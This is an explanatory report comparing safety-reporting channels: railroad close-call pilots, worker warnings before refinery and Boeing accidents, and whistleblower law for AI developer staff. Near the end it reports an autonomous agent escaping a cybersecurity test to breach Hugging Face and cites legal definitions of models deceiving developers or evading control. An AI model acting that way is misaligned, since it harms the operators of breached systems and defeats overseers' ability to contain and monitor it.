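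A shared safety database matters because a single airline may see a problem too rarely to recognise it. The FAA has had a system for sharing safety data since 2007, and the news site HSToday reports that it held data from 41 airlines by September 2020. The FAA says those airlines account for 99 percent of air carrier operations. This wide coverage helps analysts find patterns, but leaves researchers with hardly any airlines outside the system to compare. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2009 audit, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits*, does not provide that comparison, because its stated objective was to assess how the FAA ran the programme.

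### Close calls on four railroads

American railroads provided a better test because close-call reporting was new to them. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, began its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. Railroad workers had unusual reasons to keep quiet. Under a 1908 law, injured workers receive compensation only if they can prove that the railroad was negligent, and the amount depends on each side's share of the blame, so each side gains from blaming the other.

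Under C3RS, a worker sends a report to an outside body. During the pilots, either NASA or the Bureau of Transportation Statistics received the reports and removed the names. A peer review team of workers, managers and an FRA inspector then reviews each report for causes and recommends changes to senior managers. In return for reporting, workers are protected from discipline for certain violations.

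Ranney and colleagues followed sites at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak for five years each, and identify them in the results only by number. They compared accident rates before and after the programme, and at two sites they also used a comparison area on the same railroad. The measures in the table differ because the railroads supplied different data.

| Site | Derailments before | Derailments after | Change | Change at comparison area |
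|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 per 100,000 cars moved (human error only) | 2.87 | Down 41% | Up 9%, not significant |
| 2 | 0.80 a month (caused by damaged switches) | 0.56 | Down 30% | None available |
| 3 | 3.2 a month (in yards) | 2.6 | Down 20%, not significant | None available |
| 4 | 22 a year (all causes) | 15 | Down 32% | Down 40% |

Site 1 has the strongest result. The fall was large and lasted nearly five years, and the comparison area had no similar fall. The railroad was also recording more damaged switches than before, so careless record-keeping probably doesn't explain the fall. But Site 1 started with more than twice the derailment rate of its comparison area. A place with an unusually bad record often improves a little without any help, and managers there may have tried other remedies at the same time.

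Derailments from human error fell by 41 percent at Site 4, the same figure as at Site 1, but they also fell by 39 percent in the parts of the railroad without the programme, so the programme probably had little effect on them at Site 4. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison area, so a general improvement across the railroad could account for some of their gains.

Other evidence also suggests that the programme reduced derailments at Site 2. Workers said that crews who damaged a switch used to try to repair it themselves to avoid punishment. Some of those repairs were poor, and the next train would derail. Once protected from discipline, crews told their supervisor, and a qualified person fixed the switch. Derailments rose again in the months when nobody reported a damaged switch, which a general trend would not easily explain. Winters during the programme were unusually severe, so the evaluators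 adjusted for snow and estimated that derailments would have fallen by close to 50 percent in normal weather.

However, they defined a month of "high usage" as one with at least one such report only after the interviews had suggested this explanation. The choice was sensible, but it made the results more likely to support the explanation. For injuries, they instead defined high usage by whether the site was making changes that might plausibly prevent them. Injuries among train crews and other transportation staff fell by 18 percent in those periods, from 9.29 to 7.60 a month. Injury rates at Sites 3 and 4 did not improve, and Site 1 did not provide injury data because its managers thought the changes there had little to do with injuries.

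The FRA paid for the evaluation and one of its employees was a co-author, so the evaluators were not fully independent of the programme. But they reported the failure at Site 4 in detail and listed the limits of their work.

Many railroads remained unconvinced. Both freight railroads in the study eventually left, and by August 2022 only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads took part, according to GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads committed to joining. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot by one of them at three terminals. Workers did not trust the system, and their reports often lacked the detail that the review teams needed. The railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, and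 it planned this pilot to last 12 months, though it later extended it to about 18. The evaluation covered only how the railroad set up the system, so it does not show whether the system reduced accidents.

### What seems to make the difference

Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per worker as any other site. Ranney and colleagues thought that some workers there reported mainly to gain protection from discipline and gave too little detail to find a cause. Managers had introduced a harsher discipline system, and one worker who had reported an event lost six months of work over an offence related to his report. Workers' representatives did not help carry out the recommended changes. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 percent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 percent at Sites 1 and 2.

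The other three sites each had a senior manager who championed the programme, workers who helped to make the changes, and ways of settling disputes that maintained trust. This fits the view that reporting works only if managers respond to it. But there were only four sites, and the evaluators relied partly on interviews to rate how well each one ran the programme. People at a site where derailments had fallen would probably describe the programme more favourably.

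The case for independent representatives is less clear. Reilly et al. estimated almost the same benefit for committees with no union-chosen members as for committees where unions chose everyone, and a smaller benefit for mixed committees, a pattern with no obvious explanation. Later British studies did not resolve this. The mining and construction results favour unions, but unions do much more than choose representatives. On the railroads, unions had seats on the review teams at every site, including the one that failed, so union membership was clearly not enough there.

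None of these studies isolates the effect of training. The closest thing to a test happened by chance at Site 2, when many members of the review team left at once. Their replacements took a long time to learn the work, and for more than a year the site made few changes aimed at injuries. Injury rates returned to roughly their old level. The British surveys could not have detected a problem like this, because they recorded only whether a committee existed and who chose its members. Nichols and colleagues wanted future research to examine whether committees had financial powers, and whether representatives received training and time for the job. The surveys would have counted a committee that met twice a year on minor matters the same as one that could get a machine replaced. This may be why the average effect looks so small and unstable, but committees may also do little.

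### From injuries to rare accidents

Even if participation reliably reduced injuries, it might not prevent disasters. Injuries can fall while process safety stays poor, as happened at BP's refineries, and a committee could improve ladder safety and glove use without ever discussing relief valves. Morantz's results on deaths are more relevant because they concern severe harm, but a mine could reduce deaths from everyday hazards without becoming less likely to explode.

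Derailments are more like process accidents than cuts and sprains are, because they often come from a system fault that someone already knew about. However, most derailments in the railroad study were minor, low-speed events in yards, which are very different from a train derailing at speed. At Site 1, the monthly cost of accidents from human error fell by 53 percent, which was not statistically significant. That figure excludes one month, which the evaluators removed because a single derailment caused more than $2 million of damage. Removing an outlier is normal practice, but this one was the kind of event that matters most for preventing major accidents.

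Excess speed was the most common subject of the railroad reports, but the evaluators could not find a reliable way to measure whether the programme had reduced it. They considered counting how often engineers lost their certification, but the programme let engineers who reported themselves keep theirs, so the number would have fallen even if everyone drove as fast as before.

The damaged switches at Site 2 are probably the best reason to expect that protecting workers from punishment would help prevent some rarer accidents. Crews had been hiding a fault that could derail the next train, and they stopped when they no longer expected punishment. A refinery operator who bypasses an alarm, or a mechanic who signs for a check she skipped, creates a similar hidden danger. Protection can reveal such a fault only if someone at the site knows about it, and corrosion inside a pipe is much harder to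 notice than damage to a switch that a crew has just driven over.

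## Why have required channels failed before major accidents?

The railroad crews hid damaged switches because they feared punishment, but fear explains only part of what went wrong at the Texas City, Anacortes and Richmond refineries and at Boeing. Each company had a legal duty to involve its staff, a channel for their concerns, or both, and people inside it knew of at least some of the danger.

### Texas City, 2005

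The Texas City accident began when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid while workers were restarting a unit. The liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top of the stack and exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, all 15 people who died were in or around contractor trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the unit.

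The PSM standard covered the unit, so BP already had to consult workers and investigate near misses. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a hazard that these processes never caught. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the tower's level gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it. The hazard analyses missed that overfilling the tower could send liquid out of the drum, although anyone who had regularly started the unit could have told the team how high the liquid went.

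Workers were more forthcoming about the state of the refinery in general. In late 2004 its head hired consultants, the Telos Group, to assess safety there. They surveyed 1,080 employees, interviewed 112 people, and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions. They described dangerous conditions that persisted after they told their leaders, because "the unit cannot come down now".

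The refinery's leaders accepted these findings and presented them to BP's group vice-president for refining in February 2005. On March 17, six days before the explosion, the refinery head summarised them for all supervisors. He added that the year's safety performance so far, by which he meant injuries, "may be the best ever". BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. They had also asked for a 25 percent budget cut for 2005. The refinery head argued that this was too deep, but got less than half of it reversed.

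BP was also slow to act on its own recommendations. By the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only 33 percent of the actions arising from its process safety investigations. Its overall completion rate for process safety actions fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible said the decline began after BP removed the measure from its bonus formula. A programme of workplace observations produced 48,000 reports in 2004, but it did not typically examine process safety.

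Some incidents went unreported because people were afraid. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". Managers had introduced a "Just Culture" policy in 2004 that promised, as in aviation, not to punish honest mistakes. However, the refinery head was stepping up punishment at the same time to create a "culture of discipline", and the Telos interviews suggest that workers noticed the punishment more than the policy's promise.

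Outside scrutiny was weak too. OSHA had made only one planned PSM inspection of the refinery, in 1998. In the 20 years before the explosion, at least ten people died there and OSHA collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it found more than 300 egregious wilful violations and fined BP over $21 million.

The CSB concluded that the refinery's managers had not created an effective reporting and learning culture, and that BP's board had not overseen major accident prevention effectively. EHS Today, a trade magazine, reports that BP accepted the findings of its own investigation, but Personnel Today reports that the company "strongly disagreed" with the CSB's conclusion about its culture.

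The CSB asked the refinery and the United Steelworkers union to set up a joint programme for reporting and investigating incidents without fear of retaliation. By March 2025 the CSB had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations. The remaining one asks OSHA to extend its management of change requirement to staff cuts, mergers and budget reductions. BP had not formally reviewed the safety effects of such changes at Texas City.

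### The survey of BP's five refineries

After the accident, BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, that surveyed staff at all five of BP's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The table shows the percentage of operators who disagreed, or tended to disagree, with three statements.

| Statement | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
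|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages raising process safety concerns | 8 | 1 | 23 | 30 | 9 |
| After an incident, management cares more about correcting hazards than about blame | 16 | 7 | 46 | 50 | 25 |
| I can challenge refinery management on process safety without fear | 21 | 14 | 43 | 52 | 16 |

All five refineries had the same owner and were subject to the same federal standard, yet operators at Toledo were many times more likely than those at Cherry Point to say that the culture discouraged raising concerns. The panel thought the better cultures at Cherry Point and Carson largely dated from before BP bought them. This suggests that a legal duty to consult has little effect on whether people speak up, and that each site's habits matter more.

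BP also had a confidential hotline, Open Talk, run by an independent third party, through which employees could raise concerns anonymously. It received two process safety concerns from the five refineries in 2005, the year of the explosion, and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most hourly workers the panel interviewed had never heard of it. Others said they would never use it because they doubted that it was anonymous. Workers told the panel far more. Its members interviewed more than 700 BP employees, according to The Independent, and many workers described unreported incidents.

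The panel worked in 2006, so the answers from Texas City may partly reflect the explosion and its aftermath. But the panel compared five sites, which is unusual because most investigators visit only the site of the accident.

### Anacortes, 2010

At Tesoro's Anacortes refinery, workers were bringing a bank of heat exchangers into service when an exchanger in a parallel bank ruptured. Hydrogen and naphtha escaped and ignited, killing seven workers who were there to help with the start-up. Washington enforces its own version of the PSM standard, so Tesoro had the same basic duties as BP.

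Workers knew that the refinery's exchangers often leaked during start-up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2018) lists the acceptance of these leaks among the refinery's cultural failings. According to a draft finding quoted in the Board's *Tesoro Draft Report Public Comments*, hazard analyses had repeatedly failed to control the danger or minimise the number of workers exposed. Workers had listed their near misses during the 2006 review, so their knowledge seems to have reached the study but not led to enough change.

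One commenter on the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's draft Tesoro report called the finding somewhat misleading because the start-up work was on a different bank from the exchanger that failed. In *CSB Responses to Public Comments on Tesoro Draft Report*, the agency agreed that the leaks had not contributed to the rupture, but said that the need to deal with them had increased the number of people nearby.

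ISHN's *Vulnerable equipment, complacent safety culture led to Tesoro refinery tragedy* reports that the rupture came from long-term hydrogen damage to hot steel. Nobody had detected the damage, so operators could not have reported it even through a better channel. If Tesoro had fixed the leaks, the exchanger would probably still have failed, but fewer people might have been standing beside it.

Tesoro objected to the CSB's portrayal of its safety culture. The CSB asked the company to survey that culture at least every three years, share the results with workers and give the union local a place on the committee overseeing the survey. Washington later adopted a separate refinery rule.

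### Richmond, 2012

The pipe that failed at Chevron's Richmond refinery had been thinning for years from sulfidation, which is corrosion caused by sulphur compounds in hot oil. Unlike Tesoro, Chevron had specialists who knew about the danger. According to ISHN, the CSB found that Chevron would have replaced the piping years earlier if it had followed its own internal recommendations. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB draft report says neglect led to Chevron Richmond refinery fire* adds that Chevron fitted stainless steel in the same section of a nearly identical unit at El Segundo in 2001.

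The hazard analysis required by law did not make up for this. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) explains that Chevron relied on its team members' judgement, so a team would identify sulfidation only if someone on it happened to know about it. The standard did not require a metallurgist on the team.

Chevron's employees also had stop-work authority under company policy. Workers found the pipe leaking on the afternoon of the accident, and the unit was still running when it ruptured that evening. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* on the fire lists as related causes decisions that encouraged continued operation despite hazardous leaks and employees' reluctance to use their stop-work authority. Stopping a crude unit is expensive and very visible, and the person who does it may be wrong. It isn't surprising that people hesitate when managers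 at the same leak have decided to carry on.

The CSB therefore asked California to require elected worker representatives with stop-work authority, as it did in Washington State. CSB official Don Holmstrom told ISHN that the accident showed these reforms were "sorely needed". California's refinery rule followed in 2017.

Chevron agreed to the CSB's recommendation that it review its units for corrosion and similar damage, and the CSB closed the recommendation as acceptable in 2017. In March 2026 the CSB also closed a recommendation to California's governor and legislature (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

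### Boeing, 2015 to 2026

Boeing has a different kind of formal channel, in which selected employees check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet the rules. The company must not put undue pressure on them. In a 2016 internal survey, which the House transportation committee later obtained, 39 percent of these employees perceived such pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

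In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether new flight-control software on the 737 MAX was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. It was, but Boeing kept the design, and no rule required anyone to tell the FAA about the question. False readings from one sensor later triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

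In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that tired staff were making mistakes under schedule pressure. He asked him to halt production, but the line kept running. Official investigators attributed the 737 MAX crashes mainly to the software rather than to the factory, so Pierson's warning does not explain them, but the conditions he described mattered later.

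The 2020 certification reform law required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024. It observed a disconnect between senior management and other staff. Employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Managers who decided an employee's pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate that employee's concern. Boeing said it had taken important steps but had more work to do.

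On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened it so that a contractor could repair some rivets, and nobody created the record that would have prompted an inspection after they closed it.

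In June 2025 the NTSB attributed the Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 door plug blowout to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. No evidence emerged that anyone had knowingly let the aircraft leave without the plug's bolts, so a hotline would not have caught this error. But workers told investigators about schedule pressure and about doing jobs they had no training for, and audits had found problems with the same parts-removal procedure for years.

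Boeing said that reports to Speak Up, its main reporting system, rose by about 500 percent in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, which could mean more trust, more alarm or both. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressured a staff member who acts for the FAA to approve an aircraft that the staff member had judged noncompliant. The alleged pressure occurred in the months around the door plug accident, so it is weak evidence about Boeing in 2026. Manufacturers that year still had until May 2027 to comply with Part 5.

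### Which causes recur

The table tests six common explanations against these cases.

| Explanation | Texas City | Anacortes | Richmond | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation after the decision | Partly | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| Recommendations left open | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Reports handled by the reporter's own managers | Partly | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Yes |
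| Fear of reprisal | Yes | No clear evidence | Possibly | Yes |
| A stop-work right that nobody used | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Warnings that became normal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Late consultation is the least supported explanation for these failures. The Telos findings arrived after BP's executives had set their budget target, but the Boeing engineer asked his question three years before the first crash. Early consultation doesn't help much if the people who decide can ignore the answer without having to explain why.

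Unfinished recommendations are a bigger problem. At Richmond, the company had had the right advice on file for years but had not followed it. At Texas City, OSHA inspected too rarely to notice how much BP was leaving unfinished.

The evidence on managers is mixed. Boeing's arrangement was bad because it gave the reporter's boss control of both the investigation and her career. At BP's refineries, however, 38 percent of contractors said they could not safely challenge refinery management, compared with 11 percent who said the same of their supervisors. Many workers trusted their supervisors more than higher management, so sending every report straight to head office could make things worse.

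Fear seems to have suppressed some kinds of information more than others. Workers at Texas City spoke frankly to consultants about decaying equipment, which was no one person's fault. They were less willing to report incidents, where a report might identify who had made the mistake. Aviation's protections for people who report are designed for this second kind of information.

Protecting people who report hazards helps less when the warning signs have come to seem normal. An operator who has seen the level go off the gauge at most start-ups may not see anything to report. BP had a computer programme meant to alert managers when equipment went outside its limits, but it was not fully working. A programme like that, or an inspector from another site, may detect problems that the crew no longer notices.

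### What investigators don't see

The CSB investigates refineries that have had accidents, so its reports can't show how many others had overdue repairs and frightened staff but no explosion, though there were probably many. When BP's auditors reviewed 35 of its business units in 2004, they found weak leadership and accountability on safety in 28, and most of those 28 did not have a disaster. Toledo's operators were more negative than Texas City's on all three statements in the survey, but the explosion happened at Texas City. Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022, but that was 16 years after the survey and proves little about its results.

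Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In a refinery with thousands of workers, someone always has a safety concern, and investigators naturally look for the person who warned about the equipment that failed. The managers who received that warning also received many others, some about equipment that never failed.

The six explanations are therefore more useful for identifying weaknesses to fix than for predicting the next accident. A comparison with sites that avoided accidents would be more informative, but when a warning works, the only evidence is usually a repaired valve and a closed work order, with no federal report.

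## What formal channels do employees of AI developers have today?

In early 2024, researchers at AI developers could tell their employer if they thought a model was dangerous, but few laws protected them if they told anyone else. On June 4 of that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Since then, California and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to let some staff report dangers anonymously, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI. By early December 2026, Congress had considered several bills, but none had become law.

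### What "A Right to Warn" asked for

Less than two weeks before the letter, 16 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reports that the signatories of the letter did not think such commitments would be enough. Companies knew far more about the risks of their systems than governments did, had only weak obligations to share what they knew, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The letter asked them to:

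- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the promise could also protect someone who leaks trade secrets. The signatories conceded that once an anonymous process existed, staff should try it first.

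According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, later told a Senate committee that the agreement also barred people from mentioning that they had signed it.

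Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because most of it protects people who report illegal acts. A refinery operator who reports a skipped inspection can cite the PSM standard. A researcher who thought a new model could help someone make a biological weapon had no equivalent rule to cite in 2024, since releasing the model probably broke no law. There is also no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only for government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Most state laws protect only reports of violations, and New York is the exception.

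OpenAI replied that its staff already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a safety committee led by board members. BP's hotline was also anonymous but was little used, so having a hotline doesn't show whether staff would trust it with a serious warning.

### Who can report a danger under California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a frontier-model safety law that also covers developers' staff. The law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

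Developers don't have to publish how much computing power they use, so it is not always clear which companies qualify. In December 2025 the San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as subject to the law. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Models have grown since then, so the list is probably longer now.

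The law protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) if it causes injury or damage, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A court may have to decide how broadly to read the definition. The Institute for Law & AI points out that it could include anyone who works on information security, or only the safety team or part of it.

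A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a violation of the law's transparency rules, for example a misleading public statement about a model's risks. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

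1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The employee does not have to be right, since the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger. But she needs some basis for thinking that more than 50 people could be hurt, which is hard to establish with a new technology. Large harms can also fall outside the definition. If a criminal directed a model to carry out each step of a cyberattack, the attack would not count because a human supervised it, however much damage it did.

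Suppose a model under test gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, and managers plan to release the model anyway. A biosecurity researcher on the safety team could warn California's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company could not legally punish her. A software engineer who works on billing and saw the results in a shared document is probably not a covered employee. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations but not reports of dangers that break no law.

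The engineer may still have a protected way to report her concern. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a published promise now violates state law. If the company's framework said it would not release such a model without certain safeguards, and the safeguards were missing, she could report that breach to a government agency and section 1102.5 would protect her. This is perhaps the most useful thing SB 53 does for ordinary employees, but its value depends on how specific the company makes its framework.

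A contractor hired to test the model would have neither protection unless a court decided that he was really an employee. AI companies often hire contractors for this kind of testing.

### The anonymous process

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can disclose these dangers and violations anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the process, which is a lower threshold than the one for legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI noted that someone could therefore use the process properly, lose her anonymity and suffer retaliation, and still have no claim under SB 53 if a court found that her belief was sincere but lacked reasonable cause.

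SB 53 requires the developer to send the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. The process therefore needs a way to reply to people whose names the company doesn't know, such as a secure inbox. Investigators can also use the inbox to ask questions, which is usually difficult with anonymous reports. SB 53 is more demanding on this point than Part 5, which doesn't require American airlines to reply to the person who sent a report.

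At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that disclosure with the accused person, but it must still share it with the others. Quarterly sharing makes it harder for directors to say they never heard about a problem. It also means that senior managers will read reports that may come from a very small team, and the details could identify the author.

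The law does not specify who investigates. A company could presumably assign the reporter's own manager and argue that the process was still reasonable, although an expert panel criticised Boeing for a similar arrangement. The law also sets no deadline for the investigation. Nobody from outside the company takes part, whereas an aviation ASAP committee includes an FAA inspector and usually a union representative.

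The process also covers less than the aviation systems do. Airline employees can report hazards, issues and concerns of any size, but a researcher at an AI lab who thinks her team is too busy to read its test results properly would need to connect this to a catastrophic risk or a violation. Companies can accept a wider range of reports, and a sensible one would, because small warnings often make it possible to fix a problem easily.

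The open letter also asked for a route to an independent expert organisation and for the freedom to go public if other routes failed, but SB 53 provides neither. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, so a covered employee who went to a newspaper would have to look for protection elsewhere.

### What happens after retaliation

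An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must show, on the balance of the evidence, that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report. This shift matters because a company can nearly always find some fault in a person's work. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, soon after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't easily judge a dispute like this, so whichever side has to prove its account is at a disadvantage.

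A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other employees. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

Other remedies are less clear. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and that it lets companies keep agreements requiring private arbitration of disputes. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a whistleblower could recover damages, but calls the state's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation meagre. A $10,000 penalty is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. SB 53's larger fines, of up to $1 million, apply to failures to publish documents, report incidents or follow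 the safety framework. They do not appear to apply to a company that never sets up the anonymous process, because that duty is in a different part of the state's code.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about covered employees' disclosures. It should give the first official indication of how much people use the law. It will cover only reports that the attorney general has reviewed, so a company could receive many internal reports without the public learning of any.

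### The late changes to the bill

Early drafts of SB 53 protected many more people than the final version, covering employees, contractors, corporate officers and board members. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. After the veto, Newsom convened a panel of experts, which recommended in June 2025 that the law protect all employees, contractors and third parties.

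The legislature narrowed the bill in late August and early September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some types of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the narrowed bill, while Anthropic supported it.

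Several early supporters of SB 53 were disappointed. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that it was concerned the law would protect fewer people. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. The newspaper also compared SB 53 with federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

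Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, gave reasons for accepting a narrower law. He said that if too many people could claim whistleblower protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and he took seriously the companies' concern about trade secrets. Wiener described the bill as a light-touch law that balanced safety with innovation. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, his office said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but did not say who had asked for which change.

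Protected disclosures go to managers and government officials, and the state's public records law exempts reports from covered employees, which weakens the concern about trade secrets. California could have covered contractors and let companies require confidentiality agreements, as the PSM standard does for people who work on safety. Gandhi's worry about unfair claims is harder to assess because nobody knows how often staff would make them, but the reasonable cause requirement excludes many weak reports.

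The San Francisco Public Press's comparison seems mistaken in listing SB 53 as not protecting people before harm occurs. Covered employees can report a danger from a "foreseeable and material" risk, so they can warn about a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Three of the four types of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition only determines which employees the law covers. The threshold of more than 50 people is a much stronger reason to criticize the law, because a warning that a model might kill ten people would fall below it.

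The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how this threshold could apply. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had predicted the break-in would have been warning about an unsupervised cyberattack, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct. But she would also have needed to think that it could cause more than $1 billion in damage or injure more than 50 people, and a break-in at one company might well do neither.

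### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. That version copies much of SB 53 but removes the employee section, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not require developers to run a reporting channel.

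New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it also protects contractors and covers dangers to a single person. The billing engineer and the contractor from the virus example would both be better protected in New York than in California, even though New York's frontier AI law doesn't protect them. But they would have no right to an anonymous reporting process or monthly updates, and the company's directors might never hear about the report.

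The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's SB 53, with almost the same definitions of a covered employee and a catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must keep an anonymous reporting process, with monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly summaries for officers and directors, and that staff can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The law firm presents this as an improvement on California's approach, but SB 53 already has these features, including a hotline run by California's attorney general.

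The main difference is that Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and whether it has followed its safety framework. The audit requirement does not cover the law's whistleblower section, so an auditor would probably examine the reporting channel only if the company's framework mentioned it.

### Europe

European law gives staff broader rights on paper. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, which since August 2, 2026 have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.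 People can also report straight to the authorities. They can keep their protection if they go public after the authorities fail to act, or if the public faces imminent danger, which is close to what the open letter asked for.

Like California's general law, the directive covers breaches of the law rather than dangers. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that released the virus model without safeguards could well be in breach of the Act.

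Staff can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool that lets people report anonymously and lets the office send them questions. The directive did not apply to the AI Act until about eight months later, so early users had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

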